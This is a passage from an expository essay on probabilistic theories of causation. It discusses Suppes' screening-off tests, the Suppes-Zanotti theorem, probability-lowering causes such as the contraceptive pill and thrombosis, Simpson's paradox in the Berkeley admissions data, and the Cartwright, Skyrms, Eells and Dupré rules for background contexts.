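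Otte's *A critique of Suppes' theory of probabilistic causality* (1981) is the standard source for objections of this type. *The Unanimity Theory and Probabilistic Sufficiency* (1992) describes his counterexamples as cases where one property is probabilistically sufficient for another, as the button press is for the red light. Many philosophers apparently thought the problem minor, but the paper argues that it is severe, even for later theories that require a cause to raise the probability of its effect in specified test situations.

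Sense two avoids this error but wrongly counts the light as a genuine cause. It requires the supposed cause to have a nonzero probability within every member of the partition, and the light is never red when nobody has pressed the button. The partition into "pressed" and "not pressed" therefore fails the requirement, so it cannot be used to show that the light is a spurious cause.

Because of the same requirement, the test also fails to rule out some events that cause nothing. Salmon reports an example from Ellis Crasnow about an office worker, Brown, who takes the 7.30 bus on exactly those mornings when his secretary has arranged an early appointment with a visitor, who comes to the office at eight. Brown's bus ride comes before the visitor's arrival and raises its probability, but the appointment explains both. Since Brown never takes the early bus without an appointment, the partition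 into mornings with and without one again fails the requirement, and Suppes' theory counts the bus ride as a genuine cause of the visit.

Sense one therefore classifies both the red light and the bus ride as spurious, while sense two, with these partitions, classifies both as genuine, so each sense gets one of them wrong. The definition in Suppes' 1984 paper omits the requirement about nonzero probabilities, so one of the probabilities it compares is undefined. A program that skipped the undefined comparison would classify both events as spurious.

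Papineau describes a medical case with the same structure. A virus and a skin infection always occur together, and a fever follows. The virus may cause the fever through the infection, or it may cause the infection and the fever separately. Papineau thinks the obvious way to decide is to study the mechanism. In *The Causal Chain Problem*, Baumgartner shows that the difficulty is general, since every deterministic chain has a common-cause structure that fits the same data. He suggests that the two structures behave differently when we add factors to the model, which might give a non-empirical reason to prefer one.

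Exceptions make the problem much easier. If the light sometimes turned red on a timer, cars would stop for it then too, and the button press would no longer screen off the light in sense two. If Brown sometimes took the early bus for no reason, no visitor would come on those mornings, and the absence of an appointment would screen off the bus ride. The log has to contain enough of these exceptions to count, which limits the test's use on records of automated systems, where one step may trigger the next every time.

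### Partitions built after the fact

The partitions so far have consisted of events that someone might reasonably record. Suppes' warning about events invented after seeing the data applies to any prima facie cause that the effect follows only sometimes.

In the 100-day weather log, storms came on 38 days. Suppose we list those 38 dates and define the event "today's date is on the list". The date is settled at midnight, before the pressure drops or the mercury falls. Whether or not the pressure drops, the probability of a storm is 1 on listed dates and 0 on other dates. The pressure dropped on 32 of the listed dates and 8 of the others, so both members of the partition, listed and unlisted dates, include days with a drop. The list therefore meets every condition of sense two, and the drop in pressure, the real cause, counts as a spurious cause of storms.

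Suppes noted that statisticians would consider it scandalous to construct such an event after looking at the data. He did not want to forbid looking, because data that don't fit a favourite theory are one of the best sources of new hypotheses. But a new hypothesis should be checked against new data. An event defined by listing this spring's storms would fail that check, because the list will not screen off anything in next spring's log.

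Suppes defined genuine causes relative to a fixed set of concepts. If those concepts are pressure, mercury and storms, the list of dates is excluded. But someone still has to choose the concepts, and they can choose too many as well as too few. Ten kinds of event that may or may not occur on a given night give 1,024 possible combinations. In a log of 100 nights, most combinations would never occur, and many of the rest might occur only once, which leaves nothing to compare. Suppes thought there was no natural point at which to stop dividing the data, and pointed out that insurers need detailed rules about which variables define their classes.

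A finer partition can also undo a result. *Simpson's Paradox*, a paper named after the reversal of a correlation when data are split into groups, points out that splitting or merging data can disturb equalities as well as inequalities. Suppose we split the 40 days with low pressure in the weather log by season:

| Days after a drop in pressure | Storms when mercury falls | Storms when it does not |
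|---|---|---|
| Summer | 15 of 15 | 3 of 5 |
| Winter | 9 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| Both | 24 of 30 | 8 of 10 |

The mercury makes no difference overall but a large difference in each season. Suppes' definition requires only that some partition screen off the mercury, so it would still count as spurious after the split by season. With so few days, chance could easily produce such a pattern. But if the pattern persisted over many years, it would be odd to ignore it just because a coarser partition had hidden it.

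### The Suppes-Zanotti theorem

The list of dates is a simple example of a general fact. In *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, Suppes and Zanotti (1981) prove that a common cause can be constructed for a finite collection of events if and only if the events have a joint probability distribution. A common cause here is a variable that makes all the events independent once its value is given. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of the events, such as "pressure drops, mercury falls, no storm".

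One direction of the proof is short. If the events are independent given each value of the common cause, the conditional probability of any combination of them is the product of their individual conditional probabilities. Averaging these products over the values of the common cause gives the joint distribution.

For the other direction, Suppes and Zanotti take the finest partition, which has one member for each combination of events. Three events give eight combinations. Within each combination, every event either certainly occurs or certainly does not, so learning about one event cannot change the probability of another. The constructed "common cause" is just a label for the combination that occurs, and it is deterministic because it fixes every event.

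Any log that records all its events on the same days has a joint distribution, because we can count how often each combination occurs. Suppes and Zanotti's theorem implies that some variable will screen off any correlation in such a log, even one between a real cause and its effect, so the existence of that variable is no evidence that a cause is spurious. The theorem also doesn't show that the common cause is an earlier event, as Suppes' test requires. Suppes and Zanotti warn that the artificiality of their construction severely limits its scientific interest.

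An example with three coins shows how a joint distribution can fail to exist. Each coin lands heads half the time, and someone reports that any two of them always land differently. This cannot happen when all three are tossed together, because if the first differs from the second and the second differs from the third, the first and third must match. The reports could only come from separate experiments on each pair.

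For three variables that take the values 1 and −1 equally often, Suppes and Zanotti show that a joint distribution exists exactly when the three pairwise correlations satisfy

−1 ≤ sum of the correlations ≤ 1 + 2 × (the smallest correlation)

The coins' three correlations of −1 add up to −3, which is too low for the coins to have a joint distribution. Some measurements in quantum mechanics have no joint distribution either, so according to Suppes they cannot have a common cause of this kind, not even an artificial one. This problem does not arise in an ordinary log unless someone assembled it from records that never covered all the events together.

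The search for a common cause becomes a real test once we limit what may count as one. Suppes (1988) gives the example of a written exam meant to measure one ability. Without restrictions, the theorem guarantees a variable that explains every correlation between the answers. But suppose the variable must also be a single quantity, and having more of it must never lower the chance of answering any question correctly. Holland and Rosenbaum proved that no two questions can then be negatively correlated. So if people who get one question right are less likely to get another right, a single ability of this kind cannot explain their answers.

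## Causes that lower the probability of their effects

A cause that lowers the probability of its effect fails Suppes' first test, which requires a cause to raise that probability, and no later step can reinstate it. Salmon thought this requirement was the hardest problem for theories like Suppes'.

### The contraceptive pill

In 1976 Germund Hesslow pointed out that contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, a blood clot inside a vessel. Pregnancy can also cause it, and the pills prevent pregnancy, so women who take them might have a lower risk overall. Hesslow did not know the real probabilities, but thought this likely in a population with no other contraceptives. The figures below are invented.

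| | Chance of pregnancy | Risk of thrombosis if not pregnant | Risk of thrombosis if pregnant | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the pill | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.0034 | 0.00056 |
| Does not take it | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0030 | 0.00155 |

The last column weights the two risks by the chance of pregnancy:

- with the pill, 0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.0034 ≈ 0.00056
- without it, 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0030 = 0.00155

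The fivefold increase among women who are not pregnant is realistic. VandenBroucke (2012) puts the risk at about four times that of non-users for second-generation pills and eight times for third-generation ones.

The pill raises the risk of thrombosis by 0.0004 in both groups, but lowers the overall risk by almost two thirds. Under Suppes' definitions it is a negative cause of thrombosis, and therefore a prima facie cause of avoiding thrombosis. The pill does reduce thrombosis overall, since 100,000 women would have about 56 cases if they took it and 155 if they didn't. But it also causes thrombosis, and it cannot count as a cause of thrombosis under these definitions.

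Suppes' distinction between direct and indirect causes makes this worse. The pill still affects a woman's risk of thrombosis once we know whether she is pregnant, so pregnancy does not screen it off. If the log contains only pills, pregnancies and thromboses, the pill therefore counts as a direct cause of avoiding thrombosis. But it prevents thrombosis only indirectly, by preventing pregnancy, and otherwise raises the risk.

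The philosopher Deborah Rosen defended Suppes in 1978. She argued that even if the pill lowers the risk for most women, it may raise it for a woman with some unknown constitution N, so that

P(thrombosis | pill and N) > P(thrombosis)

This inequality does not establish Rosen's point. Suppose N is rare and triples every risk in the table. A woman with N who takes the pill then has a risk of about 0.0017, higher than the risk for women in general. Without the pill, her risk would be about 0.0047, so the pill still protects her. The relevant comparison is between women with N who take the pill and those who do not.

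In *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, Glynn (2011) adds that unknown details of this kind are not why we blame the pill in a particular case. Suppose Jane takes the pill, does not become pregnant and develops thrombosis. Glynn holds fixed the fact that she did not become pregnant. Among women like her, the pill raises the risk of thrombosis from 0.0001 to 0.0005.

### Direct and total effects

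Both claims about the pill can be true because they concern different effects. The total effect is the whole change in risk from taking the pill. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* explains the direct effect as the change in risk if women took the pill but became pregnant exactly as often as they would have without it. The indirect effect is the change in risk if nobody took the pill but pregnancies fell as though everyone did.

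- Total effect: 0.00056 − 0.00155 ≈ −0.00099
- Direct effect: 0.5 × (0.0005 − 0.0001) + 0.5 × (0.0034 − 0.0030) = +0.0004
- Indirect effect: (0.02 − 0.5) × (0.0030 − 0.0001) ≈ −0.00139

"Direct" here means only that the effect does not go through pregnancy. The pill causes clots through a chemical in the blood, so a model that included the chemical would replace the direct path with a second indirect one.

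The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the pill adds the same risk for pregnant women as for others. If it instead added 0.0020 for pregnant women and still 0.0004 for the others, the direct effect would depend on the pregnancy rate. It would be 0.0012 if half the women became pregnant, the rate without the pill, but only about 0.0004 if 2% did, the rate with it. Weinberger treats these as answers to different questions. The larger figure applies to women who start taking the pill with no change in their chance of pregnancy, and the smaller one to women who stop taking it with no change in theirs.

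Besides the counts, these calculations require the assumptions that pregnancy comes between the pill and thrombosis and that no hidden factor affects any two of the three. Weinberger argues that earlier writers on probabilistic causality were wrong to look for separate groups of women whom the pill affected differently. The pill can affect the same woman in both ways, so dividing women into ever more similar groups would not separate the two effects.

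### The golf ball and the branch

Rosen also gave Suppes an example in which a golfer's ball hits a branch near the green and bounces into the hole for a birdie, one stroke under par. A shot that hits a branch is less likely than other shots to go in. Yet anyone who watched this shot would say the branch helped cause the birdie.

| Shot | Share of shots | Chance of going in |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.90 | 0.02 |
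| Sliced, hits the branch | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Sliced, misses the branch | 0.05 | 0 |

The chance of a birdie is about 0.018 overall and 0.001 given that the ball hits the branch, so hitting the branch is not a prima facie cause of the birdie. Glynn points out that hitting the branch does raise the chance of a birdie if we take account of everything up to the moment before impact. By then the golfer has already sliced the shot, and a sliced ball can go in only if it hits the branch.

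This solves the problem when the unlikely cause is the branch, but not when it is the slice. In Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, a slice lowers the chance of a birdie from 0.02 to 0.0005, and knowing what happened before the swing does not help.

Rosen's own answer was to describe the event in more detail. If we specify the angle and force with which the ball hit the branch, the chance of it dropping into the hole is close to one. Suppes agreed in 1984, but added that we can give this description only after watching the shot. Nobody can measure a ball's flight well enough beforehand to predict such a bounce, and Suppes saw little hope of useful probabilistic analysis where causes are this surprising.

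A finer description must also do more than restate the outcome. "Hit the branch in a way that led to a birdie" is as uninformative as the list of stormy dates that screened off the drop in pressure. Angle and force avoid this problem because we can measure them on other shots, although we would have to record a great many shots off branches to find two that were alike.

Salmon doubted that describing events in more detail would always solve the problem, and gave an example that doesn't depend on a fluke. In the dice game craps, a player who first throws a 4 wins by throwing another 4 before a 7. Two dice can make a 4 in three ways and a 7 in six, so the player's chance of winning is now 1/3. Before the first throw, it was about 0.49. Throwing a 4 therefore lowers the chance of winning, even though some wins come about that way. Specifying that the dice showed a 1 and a 3, rather than two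 2s, doesn't change the chance of winning.

### The boulder on the cliff

I. J. Good had described a similar case in 1961. Sherlock Holmes is at the foot of a cliff, and his enemy Moriarty is at the top, about to push a boulder onto him. Dr Watson gets to the boulder first and pushes it, trying to make it miss Holmes, but it kills him anyway. Hitchcock (1995), in *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*, puts the chance of death at 0.9 if Moriarty pushes the boulder and 0.1 if Watson does. Watson's push made Holmes's death less likely but seems to have caused it.

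Good's solution was to insert intermediate links. Watson's push caused the death because a chain of events connected them, each strongly causing the next. This seems to work for the pill, which produces the blood chemical, which promotes clots. But the link from the chemical to clots depends on which women are compared. More of the chemical means a higher risk among women on the pill, but it may mean a lower risk among all women, because the chemical is a sign that a woman takes the pill and is unlikely to be pregnant.

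This method has a mathematical limit. Suppose D comes between F and E, and that both D and not-D screen F off from E. As with clean water and cholera, the difference F makes to the probability of E is then the difference F makes to the probability of D, multiplied by the difference D makes to the probability of E. If F lowers the probability of E, one of those two differences must be negative. Paul Humphreys proved that the same holds for longer chains in which every step has two possible outcomes and depends only on the step before. If each event in such a chain raises the probability of the next, the first event can't lower the probability of the last.

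Hitchcock's more detailed version of the story illustrates this limit. The boulder can fall only to the left, where it kills Holmes with probability 0.98, or to the right, where it kills him with probability 0.02. It falls left with probability 0.083 if Watson pushes it and 0.917 if Moriarty does. Multiplying the differences for the two links gives (0.083 − 0.917) × (0.98 − 0.02), or about −0.8, which matches the overall difference, 0.1 − 0.9. Whichever way the boulder falls, one of the two links is negative.

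A third possible direction changes the result.

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Holmes dies | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Chance of this direction if Watson pushes | 0 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| Chance of this direction if Moriarty pushes | 0.882 | 0.118 | 0 |

The overall chances of death are still 0.1 and 0.9. But if the boulder falls straight and kills Holmes, both links are now positive. Watson's push made a straight fall more likely than Moriarty's would have, and once Watson had pushed, a straight fall raised the chance of death from 0.1 to 0.3. If the boulder falls to the right and kills Holmes, there is still no chain of positive links. Hitchcock objects that we judge Watson's push to have caused the death before hearing any of these details, so our judgement can hardly be based on them.

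Hitchcock's own solution is to specify what the push is compared with. Watson's push raised the chance of death compared with nobody touching the boulder, and we have this comparison in mind when we say "Watson's push caused the death." It lowered the chance compared with Moriarty's push, which is the comparison we have in mind when we say "Holmes died despite Watson's push." Salmon had made a similar suggestion about the card game. Drawing from the deck with only 4 red cards out of 16 gives a player a worse chance of a red card than drawing from the other deck, but a better chance than not playing.

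### The decaying atom

Salmon described a hypothetical atom as a case that neither Rosen's method nor Good's could handle. The atom starts at its fourth energy level and drops to the ground level, numbered zero, sometimes skipping levels.

| Current level | Possible next levels |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 with probability 3/4, or 2 with probability 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 with probability 3/4, or 0 with probability 1/4 |
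| 2 | 1 with probability 1/4, or 0 with probability 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 with probability 1 |

The chance that the atom passes through level 1 is

3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 10/16

Suppose an atom goes from energy level 4 to level 2 and then to level 1. Once it has reached level 2, its chance of reaching level 1 is only 1/4. Salmon regarded this sequence as a causal chain, although reaching level 2 made reaching level 1 less likely.

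Rosen's method fails here because, once we have specified the type of atom and its energy level, no other fact affects what the atom does next. Good's method also fails, because nobody can track the atom between levels, even in principle, so there are no intermediate events to insert.

Suppes denied that the sequence is causal, because reaching level 2 is a negative cause of reaching level 1, even for an atom that did both. He suggested imagining more extreme probabilities. If atoms at level 3 almost always went on to level 1 and atoms at level 2 almost never did, we would say that an atom had reached level 1 in spite of passing through level 2.

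This seems right for Salmon's atom, because an atom is less likely to reach level 1 from level 2 than from level 3 or level 4. The chance is 3/4 from level 3 and 10/16 from level 4, given enough time to decay. The atom has no alternative with a lower chance, comparable to walking away from the card table.

Glynn reaches the opposite verdict about a different atom, which goes from level 4 to level 3 with probability 0.4, to level 2 with probability 0.4, and straight to the ground level with probability 0.2. Passing through level 2 still lowers the chance of reaching level 1, which is 0.25 for atoms that do so and 0.5 for the rest. But among atoms that bypass level 3, those that reach level 2 have a 0.25 chance of reaching level 1 and the others have none, so Glynn counts level 2 as a cause. This comparison is impossible for Salmon's atom, because every atom that bypasses level 3 goes to level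 2.

Suppes' answer is harder to accept in the boulder case, because it would mean denying that Watson's push caused the death of the man the boulder crushed. Suppes chose not to define causal chains formally because people's intuitions about such cases conflict.

### Continuous processes

Salmon thought that all these theories were wrong to build causation out of probabilities among separate events. He wanted to start instead with the continuous physical processes that carry causal influence from one place to another, as in the pool example. The branch helped to cause the birdie because the ball's flight connects the two, and Watson's push caused the death because the falling boulder connects them. It does not matter that other processes would have made either outcome more or less likely.

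The atom is a problem for this theory too. Salmon said that continuous processes join causes to their effects "except, perhaps, in some instances in quantum mechanics", and the atom's jumps look like such instances. Treating the atom itself as the continuous process, since it exists throughout, would connect every earlier state of the atom to every later one, whether the earlier state made the later one more likely or less.

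Hitchcock makes this objection with an example from Nancy Cartwright. A gardener sprays a healthy poison oak plant with a weedkiller that cuts its chance of surviving the month from 0.9 to 0.1, and the plant survives. The plant is a continuous process connecting the spraying to its survival, but we wouldn't say that the spraying caused it to survive. Processes can show that two events are connected, but we still need probabilities to tell whether one helped or hindered the other.

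A theory based on continuous processes also has trouble with omissions. A farmer's failure to water a crop can cause the crop to fail, but Glynn doubts that an omission has a location from which a continuous process could start. Salmon did not want to discard probabilities, and expected a satisfactory theory to borrow heavily from Reichenbach and Suppes.

### What a screening program misses

The golf ball, boulder and atom examples are mainly a problem for claims about actual causation, that is, about what caused a particular event. Balls that hit branches go in less often than others, and pushes like Watson's would kill fewer people than pushes like Moriarty's. A program that counted many such events and classified the branch hits and Watson-like pushes as preventive would be right about the general pattern. It would be wrong only if someone used the result to decide what killed Holmes,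 which is the kind of question that structural accounts of actual causation are meant to answer.

The pill example is also a problem for general causal claims. "The pill causes thrombosis" is true of the pill's effect on the blood, whoever takes it, but whether a program detects this depends on how many women who don't take the pill become pregnant. In every row of the table below, the pill adds 0.0004 to a woman's risk whether or not she is pregnant, and the overall risk for women on the pill is 0.00056.

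| Chance of pregnancy without the pill | Risk of thrombosis without the pill | Result of the prima facie test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00155 | The pill prevents thrombosis |
| 15.8% | 0.00056 | No connection |
| 10% | 0.00039 | The pill causes thrombosis |

Recording pregnancies would not correct the first two results, because the pill has already failed the first test. Combining events does not help in the first row either, because women who take the pill and do not become pregnant have a risk of 0.0005, which is lower than the risk of about 0.00105 for all women if half of them take the pill. The harm appears only if the program compares pill users with non-users among women who are not pregnant, or among women who are.

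A program could make such comparisons for every event between a possible cause and its effect. But it would then miss causes that work entirely through an intermediate event, as unprotected sex causes AIDS through HIV infection. Someone has to decide whether to look for the direct effect or the total effect.

Suppose instead that the pregnancies came first, and that pregnant women seldom took the pill. The counts could be the same, but the pill could not have prevented any of those pregnancies, so its total effect would be harmful. A program using Suppes' conditions would still discard the pill as a cause at the first step. It would then miss the total effect as well, even though its data had the right time stamps and recorded pregnancy, the common cause.

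A causal graph does not require causes to raise the probability of their effects. Weinberger explains in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* that an arrow from the pill to thrombosis means only that the pill makes some difference, and the probabilities determine the size and direction of that difference. The arrow is therefore compatible with all three rows of the table. However, a program that rules out an arrow whenever two variables are independent overall would miss the pill's direct effect in the middle row.

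The way a program defines its events can also hide a cause. In an example from Glynn, patients recover with probability 0.9 after a high dose of a drug, 0.4 after a low dose and 0.1 after none. If doctors choose each option equally often, the chance of recovery is 0.4 with a low dose and 0.5 without one, because the patients without a low dose include those on high doses. A program that logs "low dose" as an event would report that a low dose hinders recovery. If doctors instead gave 10% of patients a high dose, 30% a low dose and 60% nothing, the chance of recovery without a low dose would be about 0.21, and the program would report that a low dose helps.

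## Interacting causes and the demand to hold the background fixed

Comparing pregnant women only with other pregnant women can reveal the pill's harm even when it doesn't show in the overall figures. Several philosophers have built such comparisons into the definition of a cause. They kept Suppes' idea that causes raise the probability of their effects, but applied it within background contexts. A background context specifies whether each of the other factors relevant to the effect is present or absent.

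### Simpson's paradox

Suppose that half of all people smoke, that people in the country smoke much more than people in the city, and that city pollution causes more lung cancer than smoking does. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the figures are invented.

| | Share living in the country | Risk of lung cancer in the country | Risk in the city | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
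| Smokers | 90% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.035 |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.055 |

Smoking adds 0.02 to the risk in both places, yet smokers have the lower overall risk because most of them breathe clean air. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by E. H. Simpson, although a textbook by Yule had discussed it at length decades earlier. It can occur because an overall probability is a weighted average. If C is the cause, E the effect and K ranges over the contexts, then

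P(E|C) = Σ P(E|C and K) × P(K|C)

The weights for non-smokers are P(K|not-C) instead. When the two sets of weights differ, the overall risks reflect where people live as well as whether they smoke.

Under Suppes' definitions, smoking is a prima facie cause of avoiding lung cancer in this population. Where people live does not screen off this relationship, because smoking changes the risk in both places. If the data contain no other earlier events, smoking counts as a genuine cause of avoiding lung cancer.

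Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, thought that in every known counterexample to probability raising, the cause is correlated with some stronger factor. In one that she took from Salmon, someone picks a piece of uranium or polonium at random and puts it in front of a Geiger counter. The chance of a large number of clicks is 0.1 with uranium and 0.9 with polonium, or 0.5 overall. Uranium lowers the chance only because the more active polonium is absent whenever uranium is present. Holding the polonium fixed solves the problem in principle, but it means comparing uranium with no radioactive material at all, a case that a log of these draws would not contain.

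### Admissions at Berkeley

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at Berkeley. According to the University of Toronto's *Confounding variables and Simpson's paradox*, the university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* gives the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
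|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

About half of these men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants, but only 7% of the women did.

Suppes saw no paradox here. In his view, being male is a prima facie cause of admission, and dividing the data by department is a way to show that a prima facie cause is spurious. He said he was ignoring time order, but it matters here. Applicants choose a department long after their sex is settled, so under Suppes' own definitions that choice could show only that sex is an indirect cause.

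Cartwright also holds the department fixed, although her rule is not to hold fixed anything that the supposed cause brings about. If being a woman influences which department someone applies to, then under this rule the department should not be held fixed. Comparing applicants within departments still seems right for a charge of discrimination by admissions staff, because that charge concerns the direct effect of an applicant's sex on admission. This comparison does not explain why women applied to the departments they did.

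### Two coins and two poisons

A cause can also disappear from the overall figures without being correlated with anything. Suppose A and B are heads on two independent tosses of a fair coin, and the probability of a later event E depends on both:

| Probability of E | B occurs | B does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| A occurs | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A does not occur | 0.9 | 0.1 |

P(E|A) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, which equals P(E), so A is not a prima facie cause of E, and neither is B. Yet A raises the probability of E from 0.1 to 0.9 when B is absent, and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 when B is present. A and B are interacting causes, also called mixed causes.

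Testing the conjunction "A and not B" finds the connection, since E has probability 0.9 when the conjunction occurs and 0.5 overall. "B and not A" also passes. However, a program that tests events one at a time will never try either conjunction. Even testing pairs is not always enough. If there were three coins and E were likely only when an odd number landed heads, every single event and every pair would fail the test, and only combinations of all three would pass.

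The effects of A cancel because B occurs exactly half the time. If B occurred 40% of the time, P(E|A) would be 0.58 and P(E|not-A) would be 0.42, so A would be a prima facie cause of E. If B occurred 60% of the time, the two probabilities would swap and A would be a negative cause.

Cartwright gives a less artificial example. Swallowing either an acid poison or an alkali poison may kill someone, but swallowing both may do no harm. She counts three causal truths: acid without alkali causes death, alkali without acid causes death, and the two together do not.

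Cartwright argues that we can't make just any factor count as a cause by considering only the occasions when it works. On her view, a cause must interact with some other causal factor, and there may be no factor, or combination of factors, that is present on exactly those occasions and itself qualifies as a cause.

Twardy and Korb (2004) point out in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation* that interacting causes may reinforce each other rather than reverse each other's effects, so that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Each cause may then raise the probability of the effect in every context, and Suppes' first test can detect both.

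### Four rules for background contexts

Cartwright's rule is that C causes E if and only if, for every context K,

P(E|C and K) > P(E|K)

The contexts are all the combinations of the other causes and preventers of E, except those that C itself causes, which are left out because they could screen C off from E. Cartwright also exempts contexts in which E is certain with or without C, provided that E is not certain in every context.

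Brian Skyrms proposed a weaker rule in 1980. C must never lower the probability of E, and must raise it at least once:

- P(E|C and K) ≥ P(E|not-C and K) for every K, and
- P(E|C and K) > P(E|not-C and K) for at least one K.

Ellery Eells classified causes instead of choosing one relation to call causation. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, sets out the four categories. Within a given population, C is

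- positive for E if P(E|C and K) > P(E|not-C and K) for every K,
- negative if the first probability is lower for every K,
- neutral if the two are equal for every K, and
- mixed in all other cases.

Eells also required causes to precede their effects. Cartwright had not required this. She argued that the contexts for testing whether C causes E differ from those for testing whether E causes C, and that this difference should be enough to tell cause from effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davis and Eells showed that her rule would still sometimes count an effect as a cause of its own cause.

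John Dupré preferred an average. C causes E if and only if

Σ P(E|C and K) × P(K) > Σ P(E|not-C and K) × P(K)

This differs from comparing the overall probabilities in that both sides now use the same weights, the shares of the contexts in the whole population. In the smoking example, half the population lives in the country, so the weighted risk is 0.055 for smokers and 0.035 for non-smokers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* notes that Eells used the difference between the two sides, here 0.02, as a measure called the average degree of causal significance. (Average significance, a score used on time series, averages over other prima facie causes one at a time and so avoids full contexts.)

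The two-coin example is a problem for Cartwright's rule. If we hold A fixed, B raises or lowers the probability of E depending on A. If we don't, B makes no difference. Either way, B counts as neither a cause nor a preventer of E, so the rule doesn't require us to hold B fixed when we test A. But if we don't hold B fixed, A makes no difference either. Eells avoided this problem by also holding fixed any factor that interacts with the supposed cause.

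### Dupré's rare gene

Suppose smoking raises the risk of lung cancer from 0.01 to 0.12 in almost everyone, but one person in a thousand has a gene that reverses the effect, so smoking lowers their risk from 0.01 to 0.005. The gene is equally common among smokers and non-smokers. The example is Dupré's, but the figures are invented. The table compares this case with coin A and with a match that lights only if there is oxygen.

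| Rule | Striking the match | Smoking, given the rare gene | Coin A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartwright | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Skyrms | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Eells | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Dupré | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

The average risk is 0.1199 for smokers and 0.01 for non-smokers, so under Dupré's rule the gene hardly matters. Under Cartwright's and Skyrms' rules, a single carrier makes it false that smoking causes lung cancer in the population as a whole. Nobody can rule out such a gene. Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality: A Rejoinder to Ellery Eells*, concludes that under those rules we would have no reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer, and that philosophy would have vindicated the tobacco industry's apologists.

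Eells (1987), in *Probabilistic Causality: Reply to John Dupré*, defended the requirement that a cause act in the same direction in every context. He handled the gene example by relativising causal claims to populations, so that smoking is a mixed cause of cancer in the whole population, a positive cause among people without the gene and a negative cause among carriers. This describes the facts more precisely than simply saying "smoking causes cancer". But Dupré objects that we could not say which population a causal claim was about until we had found every factor relevant to the effect.

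Eells also objected to averages. Suppose smoking prevents heart attacks in people who exercise and causes them in people who don't. Under Dupré's rule, whether smoking causes heart attacks then depends on how many people exercise, just as the verdict on coin A depends on how often B occurs. Eells called average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". Dupré accepted this dependence and saw nothing odd in it. He argued that a different human biochemistry could have made smoking protect the heart, so our habits might also affect what smoking does to us.

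Twardy and Korb criticise the unanimity requirement as too lax. A treatment that improves survival by 300% in one group of cancer patients and 5% in another meets the requirement, but a doctor would want to know about the difference.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute between Eells and Dupré is about how to use the word "cause", since the two need not disagree about any of the probabilities. That seems right, but the rules require very different evidence. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so apart from accidents of sampling, each context is equally common in both groups. P(E|C) then equals Dupré's average, and we can apply his rule by comparing the overall rates in the two groups, without identifying any contexts. Suppes' first test gives the same answer. Cartwright's rule requires us to check every context separately, even after a perfect trial.

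Cartwright herself averaged over contexts in her account of how to decide what to do. Someone who is choosing whether to smoke and doesn't yet know whether they will exercise should weight the risk in each context by the probability of that context. Her formula is close to Dupré's, but it compares people who follow a strategy with everyone in the same context, rather than only with those who don't follow it.

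### Choosing contexts requires causal knowledge

All four rules require us to hold fixed the other factors relevant to the effect, so we can't apply them without already knowing some causes. Cartwright admitted that her rule was not an analysis of causation, since "causes" appears on both sides of it. She thought it still restricted which causal claims could be true together. Some sets of probabilities are compatible with only one set of causal laws, but most are compatible with several, so two worlds could match in every probability and still differ in what causes what.

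Cartwright illustrated the need for causal laws with a letter from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. Its policyholders lived longer on average than the customers of commercial insurers, but the company pointed out that buying a policy would not lengthen anyone's life. In her view, only causal laws can explain why stopping smoking is an effective way to live longer and buying the policy is not.

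An obvious way to avoid the circle is to hold everything fixed, or at least everything that happened before the supposed cause. A program can identify earlier events from their time stamps without knowing any causes. Cartwright objected that dividing the data too finely can be as bad as dividing them too coarsely. If the difference between men's and women's admission rates at Berkeley had disappeared only after grouping applicants by how well they roller-skated, nobody would have accepted this as a defence. We accept the division by department because we already know that applying to a popular department makes rejection more likely.

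Someone might reply that an irrelevant factor could reverse a correlation only by accident, and that the true probabilities would show no such effect. Cartwright answered that some misleading correlations persist over time and in repeated random samples, so no ordinary statistical test would rule them out. Anyone who makes this reply therefore needs an account of true probabilities that explains why irrelevant factors never change them.

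The circularity is less serious for someone who already has some causal knowledge. Weinberger argues that such rules are still useful for discovering new causes by combining known ones with probabilities. For example, a researcher who knows that pollution causes lung cancer can divide people by where they live and find the effect of smoking. But a program that has only a log has no known causes to start from.

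### Too many contexts

Even a complete list of relevant factors may be of little use, because n factors that can each be present or absent give 2ⁿ contexts. Dupré put the human population at about 2³¹, so 31 factors would leave an average of about one person in each context, and many contexts would be empty. Thirty-one does not seem like many factors for something like heart attacks, and today's population, which is closer to 2³³, would allow only two more.

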